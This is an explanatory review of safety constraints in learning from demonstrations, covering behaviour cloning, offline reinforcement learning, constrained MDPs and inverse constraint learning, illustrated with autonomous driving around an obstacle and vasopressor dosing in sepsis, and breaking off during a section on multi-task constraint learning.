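# Safety constraints in learning from demonstrations for autonomous driving and healthcare

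## Demonstrations, policies and constraints

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of experts performing it. In autonomous driving, the records are logs of human driving. In healthcare, they are hospital charts, which list the treatments clinicians gave and how the patients fared. Both fields rely on records because learning by trial and error would mean crashing cars and harming patients. But the records rarely show what the experts were trying to avoid. Researchers try to compensate with safety constraints, which are explicit limits on what the program may do, kept separate from its goal.

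Two examples introduce the vocabulary. In the first, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down lorry in its lane. In the second, an intensive-care clinician treats a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Every few hours the clinician adjusts the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

### From records to a policy

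A *state* is the description of a situation that a decision is based on. For the car, it might include the speed, the position in the lane and the distance to the lorry. For the patient, researchers have to choose which information from the chart to include. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* uses 30 features covering demographics, laboratory values and vital signs. The 2025 OVISS study, which trained a model to time the start of the drug vasopressin in septic shock, used 14 features.

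An *action* is what the driver or clinician does next, such as braking and steering by a certain amount or giving a certain dose of a drug. Sepsis researchers usually include intravenous fluids as well, and divide both the drug dose and the fluid volume into levels. One model in the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* has five levels of each, which gives 25 possible actions. *The Health Gym* has four levels of each for every four-hour window, which gives 16. These grids are coarse, and a model that uses one cannot represent a safe limit that falls in the middle of a level.

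A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, for instance from the moment the lorry comes into view until the car is past it, or from the onset of sepsis to discharge or death. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert produced. A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural network, that chooses an action from the current state or from the history so far. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as a point for every kilometre travelled. It can also be given only at the end, as in the 25-action sepsis model, where a patient's survival earned a positive reward.

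Most of these models also assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action (the Markov assumption). *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians who read such studies, objects that OVISS's 14 variables leave out trends and earlier treatment. Two patients who need different doses can then have the same state, and a constraint defined on those states applies to both in the same way.

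The most direct use of demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to match the expert's action in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward and no measure of harm, so the network learns to copy the driver's habit of drifting a little to the left as well as the driver's braking for the lorry. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that cloning is sensitive to prediction errors, because one small departure from the expert's path can lead to a series of others. A policy cloned from competent clinicians can therefore still produce unsafe vasopressor doses.

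*Offline reinforcement learning*, unlike cloning, uses a reward. Reinforcement learning means learning a policy that collects as much reward as possible, normally by trial and error. The offline version learns from a fixed dataset instead, without any trials. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the dataset as a list of transitions, each made up of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The actions come from a "behavior policy", which in our cases is whoever was driving or prescribing. From these transitions the algorithm estimates the *value* of each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, and shifts the policy towards high-value actions. In principle the resulting policy can outperform the people in the records, which is not a goal of cloning.

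The records hold outcomes only for what people did. If no clinician gave a very high dose to a patient with normal blood pressure, the records don't show what would follow, but the network still outputs a value for that dose. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that such values can be arbitrarily wrong when the action lies too far from the dataset. Worse, an algorithm that looks for the highest value will tend to find the overestimates.

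A dataset's *data support* is the region of states and actions it covers, and anything outside that region is *out of distribution*. Most offline methods keep the policy close to the support or treat everything outside it pessimistically. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. It makes the value estimates more trustworthy, but actions within the support can still be unsafe, because the data also include harmful decisions, such as a dose that preceded a patient's death.

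### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to keep safety apart from reward is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It gives every step a second number, the *constraint cost*, which measures unsafety. The policy should then solve this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon$$

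Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and T is the last step. The reward is r and the constraint cost is c. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward or cost 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight. E_π is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, since traffic and patients both involve chance. The cost limit is ε. If there are several hazards, each has its own cost and limit.

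In the driving example, the cost c can be 1 if the car hits the lorry and 0 otherwise. If a drive ends at the first collision and we ignore discounting, the left side of the constraint is the probability of a collision. Setting ε to 0.001 then permits, on average, one collision per thousand drives. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) recommend 0-or-1 costs in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because the limit is then a rate that people can understand and debate.

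The constraint limits only the average over patients, so a policy can satisfy it while greatly exceeding the limit for one patient. Suppose c is 1 for each hour the vasopressor dose exceeds the ward's ceiling, and ε is 2. A policy that keeps 99 patients under the ceiling and holds the hundredth above it for 200 hours averages exactly 2, so it satisfies the constraint. Discounting loosens the limit further because violations late in a stay barely count.

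A constraint can instead apply at every step: c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w for every t in every trajectory, where w is the maximum cost allowed for a single step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) reasonably puts collision avoidance in this category, since safe drives do not make up for a collision. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names healthcare as another field where researchers use per-step constraints. The threshold can also change over time, as speed limits do along a road.

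*FISAR* (2020) shows how to rewrite a per-step limit as a cumulative one by scoring each violation as 1, adding the scores without discounting, and limiting the expected total. When that limit is zero, the two constraints are equivalent, because a sum of non-negative costs can average zero only if violations have probability zero. For limits above zero, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes the result that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A limit of 0.001 on the expected number therefore also caps the probability of any violation at 0.001, but a limit of 2 gives no such protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

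Per-step formulations are stricter, and Wachi and colleagues note that they usually achieve greater safety but lower reward. A per-step rule that forbids only the harm itself can also take effect too late. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from the lorry has not hit anything yet, but it is already in the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which it can no longer prevent the collision.

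### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

Instead of using constraints, a designer can subtract a large number from the reward whenever something bad happens, and many have. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic safety term in driving rewards as a collision penalty that the designer sets by hand.

Suppose the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash, while staying parked earns nothing. Driving then scores better than parking for any policy that crashes less than once every 100 km. The designer has set this as the safety level, probably without meaning to. If someone later doubles the reward per kilometre to make the car drive faster and leaves the penalty unchanged, the safety level drops to one crash every 50 km.

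Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on published driving rewards. Nine of the reward functions they examined closely allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the most cautious one would have approved a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

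These reward functions are old, but OVISS has the same problem. It subtracted 20 points for a patient's death and added 1 point for each decrease in the dose of norepinephrine, another vasopressor, so twenty decreases offset a death before discounting. Murray and colleagues point out that such small rewards can add up until they outweigh the death penalty. They add that OVISS's check, which weighted all the reward components equally, gave mortality even less weight.

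The designer can raise the penalty, but a learner that still drives badly may then learn that the best policy is never to move, a problem Knox and colleagues take seriously. The designer therefore has to search for an intermediate weight, and the search quickly becomes harder as requirements are added. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time and staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, and two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

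Sometimes no suitable penalty weight exists. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and 90 degrees, under the condition that sin(x) is at most 0.5. The answer is x = 30 degrees. Replacing the condition with a penalty means minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead, where c is the penalty weight. For every c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin(x) is 1 and violates the limit. For every c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives 30 degrees.

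A problem with a single fixed reward always has an optimal policy that takes one action in each state, but some CMDPs require a policy that randomises. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses "scalarization fallacy" to mean the hope that the right weight will turn a CMDP into a problem with a single fixed reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can guarantee that the agent learns to do this.

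Constrained methods commonly adjust the penalty weight during training. The Lagrangian approach subtracts λ times the excess of the cost over the limit ε from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above ε and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer sets ε, and the training procedure adjusts λ to meet it. A fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never changes.

This approach has limitations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also show that methods of this type are not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a policy that meets a limit on the training data may exceed it on new data, and that penalties work well for mere preferences. In convex problems, roughly those whose trade-off curve has no dents, a fixed penalty weight recovers the constrained solution if the right weight is known. Penalties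 that apply only to the excess over the limit come closer to a true constraint, but according to *CSPO* (2026) they often need very large weights, which can make the policy overcautious. Even with these qualifications, a constraint differs in meaning from a penalty because it sets how much harm is permitted, whereas a penalty sets only the exchange rate between harm and reward.

### Where a constraint comes from and when it acts

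There are three sources for c and ε. The first is a person, who writes down a rule such as a maximum dose or a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. Such rules are easy to inspect but hard to write well. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a merging car needs a small gap in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but a much larger one at high speed in the rain.

The second source is the experts' behaviour. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers keep to implicit limits on speed and distance, which depend on traffic, weather and social norms. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to recover such limits from demonstrations. It usually assumes the reward is known and searches for restrictions that would explain why the experts passed up available reward.

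The third source is the data support, which concerns only whether the records contain anything similar. Suppose no driver in the log ever passes the lorry on the left. If passing on the left would have been quicker, their avoidance is evidence of a constraint. If it would have been slower, they had no reason to do it, so its absence from the log is not evidence of danger. A support model flags the manoeuvre as unfamiliar in both cases. In practice the two sources are not clearly separated, and the benchmark itself treats an action as safe to the extent that it falls within the support of the expert data.

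A constraint can act during training and during use. During training, it penalises or excludes some actions while the network learns. Training on a fixed dataset cannot cause accidents, which are the focus of much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning during this phase, because no car moves and no patient receives a dose. The constraint is meant to affect what the finished policy does, but it does not check the policy's actions after training. During use, a *safety filter* can examine each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe.

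The methods in the following sections differ in where their constraint comes from, whether it applies during training or during use, and whether it limits an average or every step. Many of the failures arise when a system combines two incompatible choices.

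## Why copying experts does not make a policy safe

Behaviour cloning copies a careful driver's policy only approximately, so the copy can be less safe than the driver. Even a small average error can end in a crash, because each action changes the state in which the policy has to choose the next one. Offline reinforcement learning departs from the experts' actions on purpose, and it is often impossible to tell from the records whether the departure is an improvement.

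### Small errors that compound

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too far left as the car approaches the broken-down lorry. The car is now off the path that the human drivers took, in a position that the log covers less well, so the next error is likely to be larger and to take the car even further from the logged positions. Researchers call this mismatch between the expert states in the training data and the states that the policy itself reaches *covariate shift*, and the resulting growth in mistakes *compounding error*.

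Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task (its *horizon*), and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Let η be the probability that the cloned policy π̂ chooses a different action from the expert's policy π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

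$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\eta$$

One factor of T comes from the policy having T opportunities to make its first mistake. The other comes from the worst case, in which the policy incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step after that mistake. Training does not limit what the policy does in states the expert never visited.

For a policy that makes ten decisions a second and differs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, T is 100 over ten seconds and the bound on extra cost is 1. Over 100 seconds, T is 1,000 and the bound is 100, which is a hundred times as high for a drive ten times as long. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost over 100 seconds would be at most 0.1.

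In many tasks errors grow more slowly than this, but in some they do grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The model receives the correct previous item during training, but its own previous prediction at test time. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the formula for this example gives about 47 wrong predictions in a sequence of 1,000.

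Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects data from the states the learner reaches. The learned policy drives, an expert labels each state with the action they would have taken, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTη, with η now measured in the learner's own states. The factor u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small steering error 100 metres from the lorry adds little because a driver can correct it, but a failure to brake at the edge of the backward reachable tube causes a collision whoever takes over. The guarantee therefore improves least in tasks where one mistake can be irreversible. DAgger also requires running an imperfect policy, which is feasible in a driving simulator but in a hospital would mean giving patients the learned doses.

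Later theory gives plain cloning a better guarantee. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of demonstrations needed for a given total shortfall can grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Their result applies to cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the network can represent the expert's policy, and that the same network acts at every step. If the expert's actions vary in the same state, the quadratic growth remains in general, although it can disappear if mistakes are recoverable.

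Clinicians do not meet the first condition, at least as charts describe them. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) found that physicians gave different vasopressor doses to patients with the same recorded state. The paper attributes the differences to the patients' histories, so training on more charts will not help a network that receives only the current state.

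### The right action for the wrong reason

Adding history to the input, a seemingly obvious fix, creates another problem. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network at Waymo using inputs that included the car's own recent path. Human drivers who are slowing down for a stop sign usually keep slowing down, so a network can predict the car's next positions well just by extending its path. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network may learn to stop only when the car is already decelerating. When the network is driving, no human has begun to brake, so the car goes through the stop sign.

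This is *causal confusion*, in which the policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action in the records rather than to the action's cause. More data of the same kind will not help much, because deceleration comes before the stop in almost every recorded example. Bansal and colleagues removed the past path from half of the training examples, so the network had to use other information. In simulation, their finished model behaved correctly in 20 scenarios, both with and without the stop sign.

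In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still list the risk that a model will rely too much on the car's own motion or its route and too little on the cameras. A dosing policy could fail in the same way if its input included the previous dose. Repeating that dose would often match the dose recorded in the chart, but the policy would miss the moments when the dose has to change.

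### Few examples of danger

Good drivers rarely end up at the edge of the lane pointing the wrong way, so their logs rarely show how to get back. The data for ChauffeurNet amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving and contained no real collisions. Hospital records do contain bad outcomes, but a death does not prove that the treatment was wrong. As Fang and colleagues note, some patients cannot recover under any treatment.

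The usual cloning objective makes the shortage worse. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) point out in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* that this objective ignores the direction of an error. If the expert passes the lorry with a gap of one metre, a squared-error loss penalises a gap of half a metre as much as a gap of a metre and a half.

Cao and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which penalises actions likely to take the car out of the set of states from which it can still finish safely. They estimate this set from successful and failed runs. They count every state in a successful run as safe, and a state in a failed run as unsafe unless known safe states surround it, since a run that ends badly may have been safe for most of its length. The method uses failures that plain cloning would copy or discard, but it needs a supply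 of them, and nobody can collect failures on purpose on public roads or in hospitals.

### What Waymo's experiments found

The experiments in ChauffeurNet, now eight years old, still show clearly what cloning lacks. Bansal and colleagues began with a cloned policy and added one change at a time. They shifted the car in recorded trajectories by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these synthetic paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the researchers added losses that penalise overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or off-road areas. In the complete version, they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to avoid teaching the network to copy bad driving.

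Every version handled simple scenes such as stop signs and red lights. When the simulated car started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend, the complete version recovered in all 20 scenarios and pure cloning in none. In 20 other scenarios with a car parked at the roadside, the complete version hit it 10% of the time, while all the others hit it about half the time. Some of these scenarios left too little time to steer around the parked car. Still, the complete version twice tried to pass a slow car and grazed the edge of the road, and Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

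Four years later, in another Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether reinforcement learning would help. They used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The reward covered only safety and fell when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. They trained a combined policy in a simulator to maximise this reward, while a second term in the objective kept it close to the recorded human actions. For comparison, they also trained a cloned policy, a policy that used only the reward, and a closed-loop imitation policy, which learned in the simulator to drive like the experts but received no safety reward.

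The table shows the share of test segments in which policies trained on difficult segments collided or left the road. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
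| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 55% less often than cloning and 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Over all segments, it did no better than closed-loop imitation and covered less distance, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

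More recently, Guan and colleagues also supported the combination. They call cloning necessary but insufficient and see reinforcement learning as most useful alongside imitation, for handling interaction and for recovering from the policy's own errors. This is a qualitative judgement about the field, not based on a like-for-like comparison of failure rates such as the Waymo study's. They also warn against comparing scores from different kinds of test, so the percentages above cannot be compared with results from newer benchmarks. They cite one of these, Fail2Drive, as evidence that even strong driving models can get much worse when conditions differ from those in training.

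### Matching the log and still crashing

The easiest way to test a driving policy is an *open-loop* test, which gives the policy a recorded state, compares its predicted path with the human's, and moves on to the next recorded state regardless of the prediction. Suppose the policy would move the car five centimetres too far to the left at every step. The measured error is five centimetres each time, because every step starts from the human's position. On the road, each step starts where the last one ended, so after 30 steps the car is 1.5 metres off course and may hit another vehicle.

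In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the car, in simulation or in reality, and errors accumulate. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite orders. On 10,000 recorded examples, Bansal and colleagues' cloned policy predicted the human path more accurately than their complete version, but it drove far worse. Open-loop tests can also hide causal confusion, since a policy that just continues the car's past motion scores well whenever the human did the same.

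A closed-loop test can still be unrealistic if the other road users follow a recording. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, other road users repeated their logged movements without reacting to the tested car. If it braked earlier than the human had, the car behind could drive into it. Of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the tested car because it was no longer in its logged position. Real drivers might have avoided some of those crashes. But a replay also cannot reveal crashes caused by someone swerving when the policy surprises them.

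Medical records allow only the open-loop comparison. If a policy recommends a different dose, the next blood pressure in the chart still reflects the dose the clinician gave.

### High values for untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning tries to outperform the people in the records, and as Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, explain, that makes a departure from the data unavoidable. The trouble starts with how many of these algorithms learn the value of an action. They add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

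$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and s' is the next state. The maximum runs over all possible actions a', including those that no expert tried in s'.

Suppose there are ten untried doses in s', each with a true value of 0. The network's estimate for each is wrong by 1, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The maximum is then 1 unless all ten estimates are too low, which happens about once in a thousand cases, so the algorithm almost always overestimates the value of s'. The update passes this error back to the action that led there, and then to earlier actions. A policy learning by trial and error would try the dose, receive a lower reward than expected and lower its estimate, but a policy learning from a fixed dataset can't make that correction.

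Fang and colleagues compared such a policy with physicians treating sepsis. The policy, from earlier work by Huang and colleagues, used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains one network to estimate an action's value and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. The patient data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and was divided into four-hour steps. Typical vasopressor doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and in studies, doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

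The dose exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of the physicians' actions and 7.44% of the policy's. The gap was wider for sudden changes, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The dose changed by more than 0.75 between two time points in 2.45% of the physicians' actions and 21.00% of the policy's. This policy was optimising a reward rather than copying physicians, so the figures do not show that cloning leads to overdoses. An accurate clone would give high doses about as often as the physicians did.

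The policy exceeded 0.9 in 7.40% of its actions, so almost every dose it recommended above 0.75 was also above 0.9, compared with about three-quarters for physicians. This pattern is consistent with the policy pushing doses towards an extreme where its value estimates were unreliable, although a badly designed reward could also produce it. The figures do not show how many patients the policy would have harmed, because nobody received its doses. High doses are also linked to mortality partly because the sickest patients need the most vasopressor.

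### How far better data and objectives help

Much of this can be fixed, sometimes without new driving data. Lu and colleagues' cloned policy failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments after training on 6.4 million unselected segments, but on 5.79% after training on 400,000 difficult ones. Quantity still mattered, since training on only the 40,000 hardest segments raised the failure rate to 7.66%. Closed-loop imitation reduced failures without a safety reward, and ChauffeurNet's synthetic recoveries fixed a weakness that remained after training on 60 days of real driving.

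Li and colleagues list conservative methods, such as batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), as ways to counter inflated value estimates. Guardian models apply the same idea to treatment policies. This conservatism leaves the policy less room to improve on the experts.

Several of these remedies transfer poorly to medicine. Bansal and colleagues could draw a path back to the lane because road geometry is known, but there is no comparable way to calculate how a particular patient would recover from an excessive dose of vasopressor. The combined Waymo policy needed a simulator in which it could crash harmlessly, and a simulated patient is only as accurate as the model of how the body responds to the drug.

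In driving, the combined policy still failed in 2.59% of the hardest segments. Its safety reward was a penalty with a hand-chosen weight, and Lu and colleagues left explicit safety constraints for future work. More data alone would not add such a constraint. A million more patient charts would strengthen the evidence that clinicians avoid a certain dose, but neither the cloning loss nor the reward would prohibit the policy from choosing it.

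## How a constraint is inferred from what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning treats an expert's avoidance of an action as evidence of a constraint only if the action would have given the expert a higher reward. A short calculation for the broken-down lorry example shows how strong that evidence can be.

### Avoidance counts only where it cost something

Suppose a driver reaching the lorry has four options. An unconstrained driver picks each with probability proportional to exp(reward), and so usually, but not always, chooses well. Ten demonstrations contain only the first two options.

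| Manoeuvre | Reward | Unconstrained driver | Driver who may not pass on the left | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the lorry | 1 | 9.0% | 26.8% | 3 |
| Pass on the right | 2 | 24.4% | 72.7% | 7 |
| Pass on the left | 3 | 66.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Reverse away | −3 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0 |

An unconstrained driver would pass on the left about two-thirds of the time, so the chance of never doing so in ten attempts is about 1 in 55,000. A driver who follows a rule against passing on the left would never do so, so adding that rule multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by about 55,000. An unconstrained driver has a 98% chance of never reversing in ten attempts, so a rule against reversing multiplies the likelihood by only 1.02.

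Neither manoeuvre appears in the log, so only the reward distinguishes them. The method therefore needs a reward that reflects what the experts were trying to achieve. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method can infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general method. They started from the *maximum-entropy* model of behaviour, which other researchers had used to infer rewards. In this model, the probability that an expert follows a trajectory τ grows exponentially with its total reward r(τ). If C is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, then

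$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \tau \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ avoiding } C} e^{\beta r(\tau)}$$

The number β describes how reliably the expert picks the best option. When β is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as β grows, the expert comes closer to always picking the best option. Dividing by Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

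For N independent demonstrations D that all avoid C, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}$$

The demonstrations and the reward are given, so the product on the right is the same for every candidate constraint and only Z(C) changes. Adding the constraint C therefore multiplies the likelihood by (Z/Z(C))^N, where Z is the sum with nothing forbidden. In the lorry example, with β = 1, forbidding the left-hand pass reduces the sum from 30.24 to 10.16, which multiplies the likelihood by (30.24/10.16)^10, or about 55,000.

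The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the behaviour with the highest total probability for an unconstrained driver while still allowing every demonstration. The strength of the evidence depends on β. With β at 0.5, the factor for the left-hand pass drops from 55,000 to about 900, because a less reliable driver is more likely to miss the best option by chance.

The method has two weaknesses with real records. If a careless driver passes on the left in even one demonstration, the likelihood of the rule falls to zero, which can prevent the method from learning it. The formula is also exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, which is not true of traffic or patients.

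### Why the smallest sufficient constraint is best

Maximising the likelihood alone leads to a constraint that forbids too much. After a ban on passing on the left, a ban on reversing raises the likelihood by another 5%, and a ban on something no expert did can never lower it. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be the constraint, the one with the highest likelihood always forbids everything outside the demonstrations. A policy trained under that constraint could do little except repeat the demonstrations.

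One remedy is to penalise larger constraint sets. Liu and colleagues describe an objective that weighs the probability of the data against the number of elements in the constraint set, with a parameter α that sets the balance. In the lorry example, the ban on passing on the left raises the log-likelihood by 10.9, and adding the ban on reversing raises it by a further 0.05. Any penalty per ban between those two values keeps the first ban and drops the second.

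Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time. In each round, it predicts how an expert would behave under the constraints found so far, then forbids the state, action or feature that appears in the largest share of the predicted trajectories but in no demonstration. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. This greedy search always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of constraints of the same size would remove.

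The test used a simulated 9-by-9 grid and 100 demonstrations of a journey from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The algorithm found a forbidden state, action and feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which hardly any sensible route to the goal would have involved. The result is a reasonable explanation of the data, but it means the inferred constraint can omit dangers that the experts had no reason to approach. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the algorithm instead forbade many things that were allowed.

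Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which other researchers had shared. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, so the change in route was evidence of a new constraint. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it did not mark every square the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

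### Learning the constraint with a neural network

A list of forbidden states works on a grid, but speed, distance and blood pressure vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s,a), a *feasibility function* whose output is close to 1 for allowed state-action pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The feasibility of a trajectory is the product of its steps' values. If θ stands for the network's parameters and r̄ for the average total reward of the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood becomes

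$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \beta\,\bar{r} - \log Z(\theta) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i), \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \zeta_\theta(\tau)\,e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

To train the network, one needs the gradient of this expression with respect to θ. The demonstrations' rewards drop out because they don't depend on θ. The gradient of log Z(θ) is an average of ∇log ζ(τ) over all trajectories, in which each trajectory's weight is its maximum-entropy probability under the current constraint. That average is what a learner would produce by seeking reward under this constraint, so

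$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)}_{\text{expert}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\right]}_{\text{learner}}$$

The expert term raises the feasibility of what the experts did, and the learner term lowers the feasibility of what the learner does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. At the start of training in the lorry example, the learner passes on the left 66% of the time and the experts never do, so the feasibility of passing on the left falls sharply. The learner reverses only 0.2% of the time, so the feasibility of reversing hardly changes. Once the learner has stopped passing on the left, it passes on the right 73% of the time and stops 27% of the time. The experts passed on the right in seven of the ten demonstrations and stopped in three, so the gradient is almost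 zero.

The full algorithm alternates between two tasks:

1. Train a policy in a simulator to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost, which is 1 minus the feasibility, below a small limit. Anwar and colleagues use the Lagrangian approach for this.
2. Collect trajectories from that policy, compare them with the demonstrations and update the feasibility network with the gradient above. Then return to the first step.

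Training a new policy is slow, so the method updates the constraint network several times for each policy and reweights the old trajectories to account for the changed constraint. It stops these updates when the constraint has changed so much that the old trajectories are too unreliable to use. The method also penalises feasibility values below 1, which serves the same purpose as penalising the size of the constraint.

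Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that can run backwards more easily than forwards. The expert robots avoided a forbidden region behind the starting point, but the learner was not told about it. The method reached expert-level reward, and so did GAIL, an established imitation method, when adapted to learn a constraint.

The difference appeared when they transferred the constraints learned with a four-legged "Ant" robot to a robot with a different body and task and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their method allowed the new robots to match an expert. With the GAIL-based constraint, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than unconstrained robots. That constraint forbade far too much, but this did not show in the original task because the experts' route remained open.

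### One constraint across several tasks

A size penalty is a somewhat arbitrary way to prevent excessive bans. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use more varied demonstrations instead. If every recorded driver is heading for the motorway, a side street that none of them enters may look forbidden, but demonstrations from drivers who live on that street show that entering it is allowed.

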